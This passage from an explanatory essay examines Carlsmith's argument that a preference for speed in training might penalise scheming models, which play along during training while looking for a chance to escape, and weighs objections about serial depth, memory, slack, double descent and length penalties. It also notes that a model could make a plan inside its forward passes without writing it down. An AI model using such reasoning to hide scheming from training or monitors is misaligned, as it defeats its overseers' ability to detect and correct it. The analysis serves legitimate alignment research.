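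Carlsmith distinguishes two ways in which training might act against this reasoning. The reasoning might lower the reward simply by displacing useful work, for example if a model writes slightly worse code because it spends part of its capacity looking for a chance to escape. Or the optimiser might apply an extra criterion that favours faster models even among those with the same reward. This would require gradient descent to respond to something that isn't in the loss, and Carlsmith raises the possibility without giving evidence for it.

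A reader of *Musings on the Speed Prior* commented that all deep networks of the same depth run at about the same speed, which makes the extra criterion hard to defend for ordinary networks. A schemer and an honest model with the same architecture would take the same time to run, so an optimiser couldn't select between them by speed. It could still select by something correlated with additional reasoning, such as larger weights. This objection doesn't affect the first mechanism, since reasoning can displace useful work without changing the running time.

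Carlsmith roughly estimates how much computation scheming would take up. In his example, a network has 1,000 layers and just under 10,000 serial steps, and a schemer uses ten of those steps to decide to play along before it starts on its task. That is about 0.1 per cent of the computation. A schemer might save parameters in return, because training can choose whichever long-term goal is simplest to represent. But he estimates that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most 0.0001 per cent of a trillion-parameter model. He therefore guesses that a schemer loses more in speed than it gains in simplicity.

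The 0.1 per cent is a share of the serial depth. It equals the share of operations only if no part of the network works on the task during those ten steps. If the reasoning occupies 1 per cent of each layer while the other units work on the task, it takes 0.001 per cent of the operations. Using those ten steps for reasoning doesn't hinder the task if the task still fits in the remaining steps. Carlsmith calls the calculation "very initial and hazy" and notes that it may not apply to models that reason in parallel or have a memory.

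Memory weakens the argument further. *Musings on the Speed Prior* points out that a model could store the conclusion that it should do well in training, and would then need computation only to look it up. Carlsmith replies that storing the conclusion takes up parameters, and that training might keep the conclusion and discard the goal that led to it.

Differences this small may not affect training. Carlsmith uses *slack* to mean how far a trained model can fall short of the best possible one. If there is a lot of slack, saving 0.1 per cent of the computation could easily matter less than when the researchers happen to stop training. He thinks both the speed and simplicity arguments could be "in the noise".

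Designers could try to make speed matter more by giving models less time or computation, but a strong preference for speed has drawbacks. *Musings on the Speed Prior* gives the example of a model that learns to predict balls bouncing in a box, where nearly all collisions in training are between neighbours. With 100 balls, checking every pair takes 4,950 comparisons, while checking only neighbours takes 300 if each ball has six. The faster method gives the same answers in training but fails once the balls start to mix. According to the essay, the preference also might not carry over to a model that searches for its own methods, because the fastest search tends to find methods that are easy to specify, which aren't necessarily fast to run.

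It also discusses evidence from *double descent*. As networks get larger, their error on new data often falls, rises to a peak at about the size where they can just fit the training data, and then falls again. If speed means small size, the fastest network that fits the data is at this peak, where error on new data is worst. If speed means low depth, this is much less of a problem, because networks with very different ratios of width to depth can perform about equally well. But this evidence comes from comparing networks of different sizes, so it is relevant to choosing an architecture and only weakly informative about which circuit gradient descent will produce inside one.

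The speed argument is stronger for models that write out their reasoning under a length penalty, since a plan that takes 200 tokens to write then lowers the reward by a definite amount. But the penalty applies only to what the model writes. If a model can do the same reasoning within its forward passes, in layers and units that its task leaves free, a length penalty discourages writing the plan down but not making it.
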